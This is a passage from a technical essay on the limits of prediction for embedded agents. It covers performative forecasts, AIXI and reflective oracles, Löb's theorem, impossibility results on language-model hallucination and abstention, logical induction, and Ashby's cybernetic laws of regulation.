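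Calibrated predictions can also be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and one point below it otherwise. The squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Average squared error |
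|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Even mix of 0.5 and slightly more | 50% | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The mixed forecast is calibrated, but it has about the highest error of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0 or 1 misses the true probability by one percentage point, but a person who relied on it would be wrong only once in a hundred cases. The extreme forecasts have lower error because they make the event more predictable.

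Researchers distinguish between stable and optimal forecasting models. A stable model does at least as well as its rivals on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the people who use one never see the data that would count against it.

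Even an optimal model can harm people. If the event in the table were an illness, a forecast of 1 would have very low error because it would make almost everyone ill. A system that influences what it predicts can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, so engineers who want it to help people need to judge it by its effects on those people as well as by its error.

### AIXI, the anvil and joint AIXI

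AIXI never has to predict a copy of itself, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. Each of its hypotheses is a program that reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. To choose an action, AIXI works out the best final action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

All of these programs take actions as input from outside. None describes a world in which physics produces the actions, so none describes what would happen to AIXI's reasoning if an anvil fell on the computer running it. This is known as the anvil problem. Some hypotheses predict that rewards will stop after the anvil falls, and a teacher might make AIXI favour them by giving it warnings or small injuries. But AIXI would still expect to go on choosing actions afterwards, and it can't learn otherwise from experience because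 the anvil would destroy it first.

An obvious remedy is to use the same program to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. Its own actions then count as evidence about the world, since each action raises the weight of the programs that predicted it. Many researchers had assumed that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter took up the question because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

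They consider what may be the simplest possible environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the percept copies its choice. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action it has just taken.

The proof relies on an earlier result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). Solomonoff's distribution includes programs that print some bits and then either stop or run forever without printing more. Its probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 therefore sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence ends.

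Lattimore and colleagues construct strings that exploit this gap. They start with an empty string and a small threshold, such as one in a million. Whenever adding a bit would give a string with a probability above the threshold, they add the opposite bit instead. Each step lowers the string's probability by more than one in a million, so the process must stop within a million steps. It stops when neither continuation has a probability above the threshold. If the threshold is low enough, the string itself is much more probable than either continuation, because a short program can print it by following this procedure. After printing the last bit, the program searches forever for another. A predictor that has seen the string therefore assigns a probability close to one that nothing will follow.

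The sequence joins many of these strings and repeats each bit, so that every even bit copies the odd bit before it. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives more than some fixed positive probability to the sequence ending there, so it never settles on predicting the copied bit.

Normalisation solves the problem by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, so that they add up to one. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.02 to a 1 and 0.0001 to a 0, the normalised probability of a 1 is 99.5%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns any computable rule that determines some of the bits, even if the other bits are arbitrary. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that with normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever actions it takes.

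Normalisation doesn't change which bit is more probable, so the uncorrected predictor's best guess must also be right from some point on. Lattimore and colleagues note that the uncorrected version can still be used for prediction. The failure is only in its probabilities, but that could still matter to joint AIXI, which uses them to calculate expected rewards.

The negative theorem also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. No computer program could produce the sequences that cause the failure. Joint AIXI isn't a computer program, so it might produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter say that it may never do so, and they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments and doesn't specify how quickly the agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events,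 but the question is open. Joint AIXI is therefore weak evidence that embeddedness guarantees error, because the one proven failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and a division removes it.

### Making room for the predictor among the hypotheses

Joint AIXI's difficulties arise because its actions come from a process that isn't among its hypotheses. Adding the process to its hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two agents who are learning about each other. The first agent works out its best policy, given a list of policies that the second might be following. If this best policy is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, so its best policy may change to one that the first agent's list doesn't include. Adding that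 one changes the first agent's best policy, and so on. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution has to be a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use it, which makes it a fixed point, like the forecast of 0.5 for the cafés.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, provide such a fixed point. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*, and the program in question may use the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

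Suppose a lamp can query the oracle about whether it will be on with a probability greater than one half, and it turns off if the answer is yes and on if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the lamp would always be off, and if it always answered no, the lamp would always be on, so either fixed answer would be false. The oracle instead answers at random, with yes half the time. The lamp is then on with a probability of exactly one half, where either answer is permitted. This removes the contradiction, but anyone who has to guess the lamp's state in advance is still wrong half the time. Reflective oracles restore realizability, which makes the agent's probabilities right in the long run, but they don't remove the errors that come from randomness.

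*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies. The class includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole class. If such players repeat a known game forever, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. The same holds for games whose rules the players don't know, if each player regularly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true.

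These strategies are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. This is weaker than ordinary numerical approximation, in which the user names a margin of error and the program meets it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is still better than anything researchers have shown for exact AIXI. But it gives no bound on the error of a robot that must decide within two seconds. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the agents in the theory need unlimited processing power. The players must all use the same oracle, which in effect selects one fixed point for everyone in advance.

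Meulemans and colleagues go further by treating the agent as part of what it predicts. Their embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, including the agent's own behavior, so they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each agent treats its possible actions as evidence about which universe it is in, and chooses the one that leads it to expect the best outcome.

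This matters when the world contains copies of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, but an embedded Bayesian agent that has learned how similar the two are expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. A delivery robot that reasoned this way would expect that if it took the alley, the other thirty-nine probably would too, so it would stay on the main road. Its prediction would be correct, but no robot would use the alley.

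An agent that is certain of its next action can't calculate what would follow from a different one. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. For an action the agent is certain it won't take, that is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every possible history a probability above zero. They say that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

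An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, even when other agents are learning at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this condition with reflective oracles. They also satisfy it with what they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult, and they prove that it exists. No one can build these idealised agents, but they are a counterexample to the claim that an agent can never have an accurate model of a world that contains it. The remaining obstacle for a physical agent is limited computing power.

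### What a system can know and prove about itself

Some limits on self-knowledge don't depend on computing power. The physicist David Wolpert studied "inference devices", which give yes-or-no answers to questions about the universe they are in. He proved that two such devices can't both be reliable about each other, provided that any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other. Suppose device A is set to predict whether B will answer yes, and B is set to predict whether A will answer no. If A answers yes and is right, then B also answers yes, which is wrong because A didn't answer no. If A answers no and is right, then B also answers no, which is wrong because A did answer no. At least one of them always makes a mistake, even if both have unlimited computing power. But one of the two could be right about everything, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular device must fail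 at its job.

The philosopher Thomas Breuer proved that an observer can't measure the complete state of a system that contains it. The reason resembles the size argument. Suppose a machine has nine bits of memory and stores its measurements of itself in eight of them. The machine has 512 possible states but only 256 possible records, so some states must produce the same record. An outside observer with nine bits of memory could tell all 512 states apart. Unlike the problem in the lamp argument, this limit comes from being inside the system. It leaves the machine ignorant but not necessarily wrong, because the machine can correctly record that it is in one of two states.

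In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead an agent's predictions are reliable. If an error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of what is tolerable, the forecast is useful for about ten days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no reasoning system can calculate this limit for every chaotic environment, because the problem is related to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. He gives only a sketch of a proof. Even if the claim is right, an agent might still be able to calculate the limit for the one environment it works in, and being unable to calculate it doesn't make any forecast within it wrong.

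Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reasoning. According to the theorem, any system strong enough for arithmetic that can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones, so a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A general proof that a successor's conclusions will be true could help a self-improving agent decide whether to hand over control, but a consistent agent can't produce one for a successor that uses the same axioms. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

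A system's inability to prove itself free of error is no evidence that it contains one. Almost all mathematicians believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but set theory, a stronger system, can prove that arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove anything, so such a proof is poor evidence that a system is sound. A system may still be able to prove specific claims about itself. For example, a robot's software might be able to prove that its braking routine always finishes within ten milliseconds, even though it can't prove that all of its reasoning is sound.

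Löb's theorem can nevertheless cause a real mistake in an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about itself. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of the $5 and $10 bills, the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to find no such proof, but it does:

1. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
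2. If *P* is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

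More computing time makes this worse, because the agent fails only if it searches long enough to find the proof. The failure is also specific to one design, since a program that read the two payoffs and took the larger one would get $10.

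## Limits of computation and theorems of unavoidable error

The lamp that does the opposite of what its forecaster predicts needs a copy of the forecaster. Xu and colleagues make language models fail in the same way without building anything, because they define the correct answers to differ from the model's.

### Right answers chosen to disagree

For this proof, a language model is any program that takes a string of text and always returns another. The possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Training produces a series of versions of the model. Version 0 is untrained, version 1 has seen the right answer to input 0, version 2 has seen the right answers to inputs 0 and 1, and so on.

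The right answer to input *n* is the first string that none of versions 0 to *n* gives. Such a string always exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only *n* + 1 answers to avoid. The start of the list might look like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | a | a | b | a |
| Version 1 | b | a | a | c |
| Version 2 | b | b | a | a |
| Version 3 | b | b | c | d |
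| Right answer | b | b | c | b |

Each version answers its training inputs correctly and every other input incorrectly, so it makes infinitely many errors. The definition isn't circular, because version *n* depends only on the right answers to earlier inputs.

If training is itself a program, another program can compute all these right answers, so some other model would get them all right. Xu and colleagues extend the proof to any collection of models that a program can list, such as all those that run in polynomial time, and construct one set of right answers on which every model in the collection errs. Suzuki and colleagues construct a single set on which every computable model errs. No program can compute that set, because the program would itself be a language model that makes no errors on it.

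These right answers are chosen only to differ from the models' answers, regardless of what the question means. If input 3 is "What is 3 + 8?" and version 2 answers "11", the proof has to count some other answer as right. The theorem therefore shows that for every model there is a possible world in which it errs infinitely often, which is much weaker than showing that it errs in ours. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the proof needs right answers defined outside the set of models, but still concludes that every model, however well trained, will hallucinate on some specific queries. That conclusion follows only if the constructed answers are actually correct.

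Xu and colleagues have a better argument that applies to some real questions. One problem they list is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, implies another. Nobody chose the right answers to defeat a model, yet no program can answer every such question correctly. A model that has to answer yes or no must be wrong infinitely often, because a programmer could correct finitely many errors one by one and get a program that is always right.

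They also say that their theorem doesn't cover a model that can consult a database or a code interpreter, because these supply information that training examples don't. But a model with a fixed database and a calculator is still a program, so the same construction produces questions that the combination gets wrong. The database helps only if someone who knows the right answers puts them in it.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the argument to models that choose their answers at random. For each model, it picks an input and counts every answer as correct except the model's most probable one. This forces less error than the lamp did, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand answers gives the wrong one only once in a thousand attempts on average.

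None of these proofs depends on embeddedness, so all of them apply to a computer outside the universe too.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of inputs can have an arbitrarily small probability, as in the depot example. To prove that training can make the probability of error this small whatever the right answers are, they use an algorithm called the Rote Memorizer. It stores the questions and answers in its training data, repeats the stored answer when given one of those questions, and otherwise outputs an empty string.

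Suppose we want an error rate below 1%:

1. Choose a length that all but 0.5% of questions stay within.
2. Only finitely many questions are that short. Set aside the rarest of them, as long as they make up less than 0.5% of use in total.
3. Each remaining question has at least some minimum probability, so a large enough training set will almost certainly contain all of them.

The memoriser can then err only on the questions in the first two steps, which make up less than 1% of use.

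The training set has to be enormous. With an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to ten characters, the formula in the proof gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples for a 99% chance of meeting the 1% target. For questions of up to 17 characters, the length of the paper's sample input "What is language?", it gives about 7 × 10²⁹. A trainer who doesn't know how long questions tend to be can still reach the target eventually, but can't work out in advance how much data it will take.

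In the worst case, a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help much. Suppose a learner has seen a million examples and users choose from two million equally likely questions. It has seen at most half of them. If the right answers follow no pattern, it can't infer the rest from its training, so its expected error rate can be at least one half. Language does have patterns, so Suzuki and colleagues don't conclude that real language models need this much data. They assume no particular pattern because it is hard to find one that is both true of language and simple enough for a proof.

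Both sides have proved theorems about worlds in which nothing a model learns from some cases applies to others. In such a world, a model can be wrong about every case it hasn't seen, and the only remedy is to train it on nearly every case. A real model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but we can't work out from either theorem how often it will get the sum right.

The memoriser also needs correct training data. Suzuki and colleagues note that an occasional wrong answer does no harm if the most common answer to each question is right. But if most of the data repeat a popular misconception, more data will only make the model more likely to learn it.

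The questions must also come from the same distribution in training and in use. If the distribution shifts but no question becomes more than ten times as likely, a memoriser that erred on 1% of questions will err on at most 10%. But there is no such limit for questions that never came up before. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be unlikely in the training data and could mislead some models.

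A low error probability offers little protection against a hostile user, who can search for a question that the system gets wrong and ask it repeatedly. Even if only one ordinary question in a million causes an error, a script that asks 100 a second will find one in about three hours on average. Engineers can fix that answer, but the attacker can then look for another.

Some guarantees do hold against an attacker. The halving algorithm's mistake bound, for example, holds no matter who picks the questions, as long as the true hypothesis is on the algorithm's list. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the right answers but need a stable source of questions.

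### How much can a system that never errs answer?

The proof counts the Rote Memorizer's empty strings as errors. If it counted them as abstentions, a memoriser with correct training data would be like the database with a calculator, never wrong but limited in coverage.

Xu and colleagues also discuss abstention. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions. But if it answers a question it wasn't trained on, there is some formal world in which that answer is wrong. The same is true of a calculator, since there is a formal world in which 3 + 8 isn't 11, but that's no reason to distrust calculators.

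*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) sets a limit on coverage that holds in our own world. Suppose a system is asked "Does this program output 1?" and must answer yes for every program that outputs 1 and no for every program that outputs 0. It may abstain on all other programs, such as those that run forever.

No program that always responds can do this. If one did, we could write a second program that contains a copy of it and asks the copy about the second program's own source code. The second program outputs 0 if the copy answers yes, and 1 if it answers no or abstains. A yes or no answer is then wrong, and an abstention leaves out a program that the system was supposed to cover.

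Mathematicians call two such sets of programs computably inseparable. Imamura's own example uses two sets of statements, those that a theory such as ordinary arithmetic can prove and those it can refute. These sets are also inseparable, so no program can answer yes to everything in the first and no to everything in the second, even if it may abstain on the rest. He presents this as an application of classical results to AI systems and claims no new theorem about computability.

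The requirement that the system always responds is essential. A program could simply search through all possible proofs, answering yes when it finds a proof of the statement and no when it finds a refutation. It would never be wrong, and it would eventually answer every question that arithmetic settles. On the other questions it would run forever, and a user who had waited a year couldn't tell whether the answer was about to arrive. (Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a system that may run forever can't cover both.)

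The theorem rules out complete coverage with no errors, but it doesn't specify how much coverage a system must give up. A lookup table can cover any finite list of questions, and engineers can always add the program on which the last version failed. If the questions come from a fixed distribution, a long enough table of correct answers covers as close to 100% of use as desired.

Some areas of mathematics are not subject to the limit. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether each statement in it is true. Imamura points out that we cannot infer from this whether a language model in use will do the same.

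### Facts that appear only once

Most complaints about chatbots concern facts about people, books and events, and the usual cause of these errors is missing information. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculate how often a model that imitates its training text well must make up such facts.

They use the example of posts about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. Suppose half of the lunches in the training data appear only once. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good then estimates that about half of future posts will describe lunches that aren't in the data. If the model's output resembles future posts, about half of the lunches it describes must be new too. But the training data doesn't show which unseen lunches really happened, and far more lunches are possible than take place, so nearly all of the new ones the model describes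 will be false.

A model is calibrated in their sense if, among claims that it generates with the same probability, the average probability in real text is also the same. With *n* training documents, they prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

With a million training documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and half of the facts appearing only once in training, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 49% of the time. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.5, the bound falls below zero, so it doesn't imply any hallucination.

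The proof generously assumes that the training documents are all true, that they come from the same distribution as future text, and that the world doesn't change. The result therefore doesn't depend on training data differing from the real world, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside on that ground. The two results are still compatible, because if the distribution of facts is fixed, the share seen only once shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and the bound shrinks with it. In practice the share may shrink slowly or not at all, because larger collections of text also bring in new obscure facts.

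The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no unseen claim is much more likely than another. This is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, which follows rules. The titles of published articles are arbitrary, but they usually appear many times, so the bound doesn't imply that a model will invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause invented references, and that better architectures or a database could help.

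They also warn that their theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A model that only repeated its training documents would never hallucinate under their assumptions, although it would be badly calibrated. Developers already give up some calibration when they train models further to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

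Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can be used as a judge by counting an answer as valid when the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. If this test misjudges 10% of an even mix of valid and invalid answers, the model must give invalid answers at least about 20% of the time, before corrections for miscalibration and for questions with few possible wrong answers. The second correction is small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers.

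If calibration forces errors, a model that never errs must be miscalibrated. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. That stage rewards calibration, but developers don't have to preserve it afterwards. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about an obscure birthday is more truthful, though it imitates the internet less well because people rarely write that there.

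In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing and a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model that is 80% confident would then lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% confident would gain half a point.

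This makes abstention worthwhile only for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns high confidence to a falsehood will still state it. The proposal also lowers coverage, and Kalai and colleagues mention theorems by other researchers that show a similar trade-off. For many classes of language, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

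### Is hallucination control impossible?

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a claim that would apply even to a model that had learned everything perfectly. He describes the parts of a language model as bidders in an auction, who compete to influence the answer. A perfect answer would have four properties:

- Each part reports what it knows truthfully.
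- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves in three different settings that no way of combining the parts can always have all four.

The argument in the auction setting relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. Roughly, if bidders have private information, a procedure that gets them to report it honestly and then makes the best choice can't always balance its payments. This matters when bidders would gain by lying, but the parts of a neural network train together on a single objective, so it isn't obvious that any of them has private interests. Karpowicz calls the auction setting idealised.

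The four properties conflict only where the parts also compete over a fact that they all hold. Karpowicz accepts that researchers would have to check this for each model and question, and he leaves experiments to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often the conflict arises, or that it arises at all in a model people use.

The property about confidence is the most doubtful. In the second setting, the parts give probabilities for the next word, and Karpowicz holds that the combined forecast can be more confident than the parts' scores justify. Suppose one part gives the correct word a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. On the usual logarithmic scale, their average penalty is 0.40. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a combined forecast of 70%, with a penalty of 0.36. Karpowicz counts this kind of difference as excess confidence, but here it is only the benefit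 of combining two forecasts of a word that turned out to be correct.

In the third setting, which resembles a real transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the excess is always above zero. But its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, and Karpowicz points out that changing the division doesn't change the model's output. The excess therefore can't measure whether the output is true.

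Karpowicz also defines hallucination as excess confidence, so a correct answer can count as one, and he states that his theorem doesn't prove that any output must be false. In his own example, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model's knowledge includes the fact that the talks took place but not how they ended. One possible response describes the talks and states that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects only that users may find this response irritating and unsatisfying, and Kalai and colleagues would count it as valid. Karpowicz's theorems may be useful for understanding trade-offs in how networks combine information, but they don't show that false statements are beyond developers' control.

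### When the answer exists but time runs out

Presburger arithmetic is not subject to Imamura's limit, but Xu and colleagues list it among hallucination-prone problems because deciding whether its statements are true can take too long. For statements of length *n*, the worst case takes at least about 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of length 50 could take about four billion steps, and one of length 100 about 10³⁰⁸.

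Xu and colleagues note that all existing language models run in polynomial time, so none of them can answer every question of this kind correctly. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit, because the larger model still runs in polynomial time. But the limit concerns what happens as questions get longer, and it doesn't imply that a model fails at any particular length.

For shorter problems, more computation can eliminate an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

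An agent that has to act before its calculation finishes could express its logical uncertainty as probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors describe an algorithm that does this using an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the algorithm's probability for that statement. Every day, a theorem prover publishes more proofs and the algorithm sets new prices. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

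It follows that the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and the price of every refutable one approaches $0. The algorithm can also learn patterns well before it can check individual cases. Suppose a very slow program provably always outputs an even number. By day *n*, the algorithm will be nearly certain that the program's output on input *n* is even, even if running it on that input would take centuries. If the prices stayed too low, a trader could keep buying these shares and profit without limit.

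"By day *n*" holds only once *n* is large enough, and the theorem doesn't give a bound. Imamura's example shows why no general deadline is possible. Suppose a program could take any statement and name a day after which its price would stay within 25 cents of its final value. We could wait until that day and answer yes if the price was above 50 cents and no otherwise. This would separate every provable statement from every refutable one, which no program can do.

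Good probabilities also don't prevent wrong guesses. If the algorithm has to bet on a distant digit of π and no efficient method predicts such digits better than chance, it will learn to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. Its best guess will be wrong about nine times out of ten until it has time to calculate the digit. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, such as in a robot with two seconds to decide.

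Shane Legg proved another limit in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He counts a predictor as successful on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. A computable predictor that succeeds on every sequence a program of up to *n* bits can generate must itself have a program of roughly *n* bits or more. This is because the predictor's own program, with a few extra instructions, can generate a sequence that contradicts every prediction it makes. If the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, the program generating that sequence would also be shorter than *n* bits, so the predictor would have to succeed on a sequence it always gets wrong.

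So no short program can predict everything, but strong predictors exist for every *n*. The limit is easy to satisfy in practice, since 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes and large language models take up many billions of bytes. Legg's other result matters more for anyone who wants a guarantee. Beyond some level of complexity, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. Engineers may therefore have an extremely capable general predictor without a proof of its general ability, although they can still test it or prove narrower claims about it.

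A system with limited time can still avoid many errors, because checking an answer often takes much less time than finding it. The subset sum problem, also on Xu and colleagues' list, is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target. With 40 numbers, there are about a trillion combinations to try, but checking one takes at most 39 additions. Similarly, checking a proof takes little longer than reading it, but no computable formula limits how long the search for one may take.

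An unreliable model can therefore propose combinations while a simple program checks them. If the checker works correctly and the system abstains when no proposal passes, it never wrongly claims to have found a solution. A worse model makes the system abstain more often but doesn't add errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that a language model can't eliminate its own hallucinations, but their proof covers only models that must match the right answer on every input, so it doesn't rule out a system that avoids errors by checking its answers and abstaining.

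This works less well when the correct answer is "no". One successful combination proves that a solution exists, but there may be no short proof that all trillion combinations fail. The system may then have to abstain or search them all.

The answers to many questions can't be checked easily. The delivery robot can't know whether a pedestrian will turn left until the pedestrian turns. For factual questions, Karpowicz proposes checking whether an answer follows from evidence that people have approved. He shows that a program can do this under certain conditions, but a false statement will pass the check if it follows from false evidence.

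## Avoiding failure with imperfect models and unreliable parts

The delivery robot may not need to know in advance which way a pedestrian will turn. If its forecast is wrong, it can still avoid hurting anyone by slowing down, looking again a tenth of a second later and steering around the pedestrian's new position.

An embedded agent's model of the world is probably wrong somewhere. An error causes a failure only if the agent acts on it, nothing corrects the action in time, and the result violates the specification.

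### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

A thermostat has almost no model of anything. Suppose one checks a room's temperature every minute, turns the heater on if it is below 21°C, and otherwise turns the heater off. Its specification is to keep the room between 19°C and 25°C. Depending on the weather and whether the door is open, the room warms by 0.3 to 1.5°C a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.2 to 1°C a minute with it off.

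If the room starts between 20°C and 22.5°C, it stays in that range forever. A room below 21°C gains at most 1.5 degrees in the next minute, so it can't pass 22.5°C. A room at 21°C or above loses at most 1 degree, so it can't fall below 20°C. The thermostat needs no weather forecast, because this holds for any weather that keeps heating and cooling within those rates, even weather chosen by an opponent.

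In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything able to control a system well has to be a model of it. If they were right, an agent with a bad model would also be bad at control. But *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that their proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex.

They prove a different theorem for deterministic systems. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that it updates consistently as it acts and senses. These beliefs may be trivial. An observer could interpret a doorstop that holds a door open as having one unchanging belief, that the door is in a state from which it will stay open. The thermostat needs little more than the beliefs "below 21" and "21 or above".

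The thermostat does rely on the room's heating and cooling rates staying within limits. These limits resemble an infra-Bayesian hypothesis because they leave the exact rates open. If a window breaks in January and the room loses heat even with the heater on, the thermostat will measure the falling temperature every minute but be unable to stop it.

### Fewer responses than disturbances

An agent smaller than its world may have fewer responses than the world has ways to disturb it. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, analyses this with a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response that the regulator (here, the agent) can choose once it knows the disturbance, and each cell is the outcome. He assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

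With 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses, the regulator must use at least one response for 20 or more disturbances, because 50 × 19 is 950. Those disturbances lead to at least 20 different outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. He stresses that no new device or discovery could overturn it, because it is a fact about how one can arrange items in a rectangular table. It would therefore also apply to a computer outside the universe.

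The 20 outcomes are a failure only if some of them are unacceptable. The thermostat has just two responses, so changes in the weather lead to many different temperatures, but all are between 20°C and 22.5°C.

One of Ashby's exercises makes a similar point. A butler is expecting one of three guests and has only whisky, gin and sherry. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler can satisfy whoever comes with just gin for Mrs B and sherry for either man.

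The assumption about the columns may also be false, because many environments absorb disturbances without any response from the agent. Thick walls keep a room at about the same temperature through many different gusts of wind. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, calls this buffering. If each response gives the same outcome for 20 different disturbances, the minimum in the example falls from 20 outcomes to one. The agent may also have time to respond more than once. Two responses in a row, each chosen from 50, allow 2,500 combinations, more than the number of disturbances.

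Having many responses doesn't guarantee success either. The law gives a minimum number of outcomes but doesn't specify which ones. A robot with 1,000 different steering commands may still have none that avoids a cyclist who is already too close.

### When the correction comes too late

Ashby also shows that a regulator can't be perfect if its only information about disturbances comes from the errors they cause. His example is a water bath controlled by a thermostat. The thermostat can't respond to someone approaching with a cold flask, because it receives no information until the water starts to cool. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would never receive any information about the flask. So this type of regulator always leaves some error, although a faster and more sensitive thermometer can make the error smaller.

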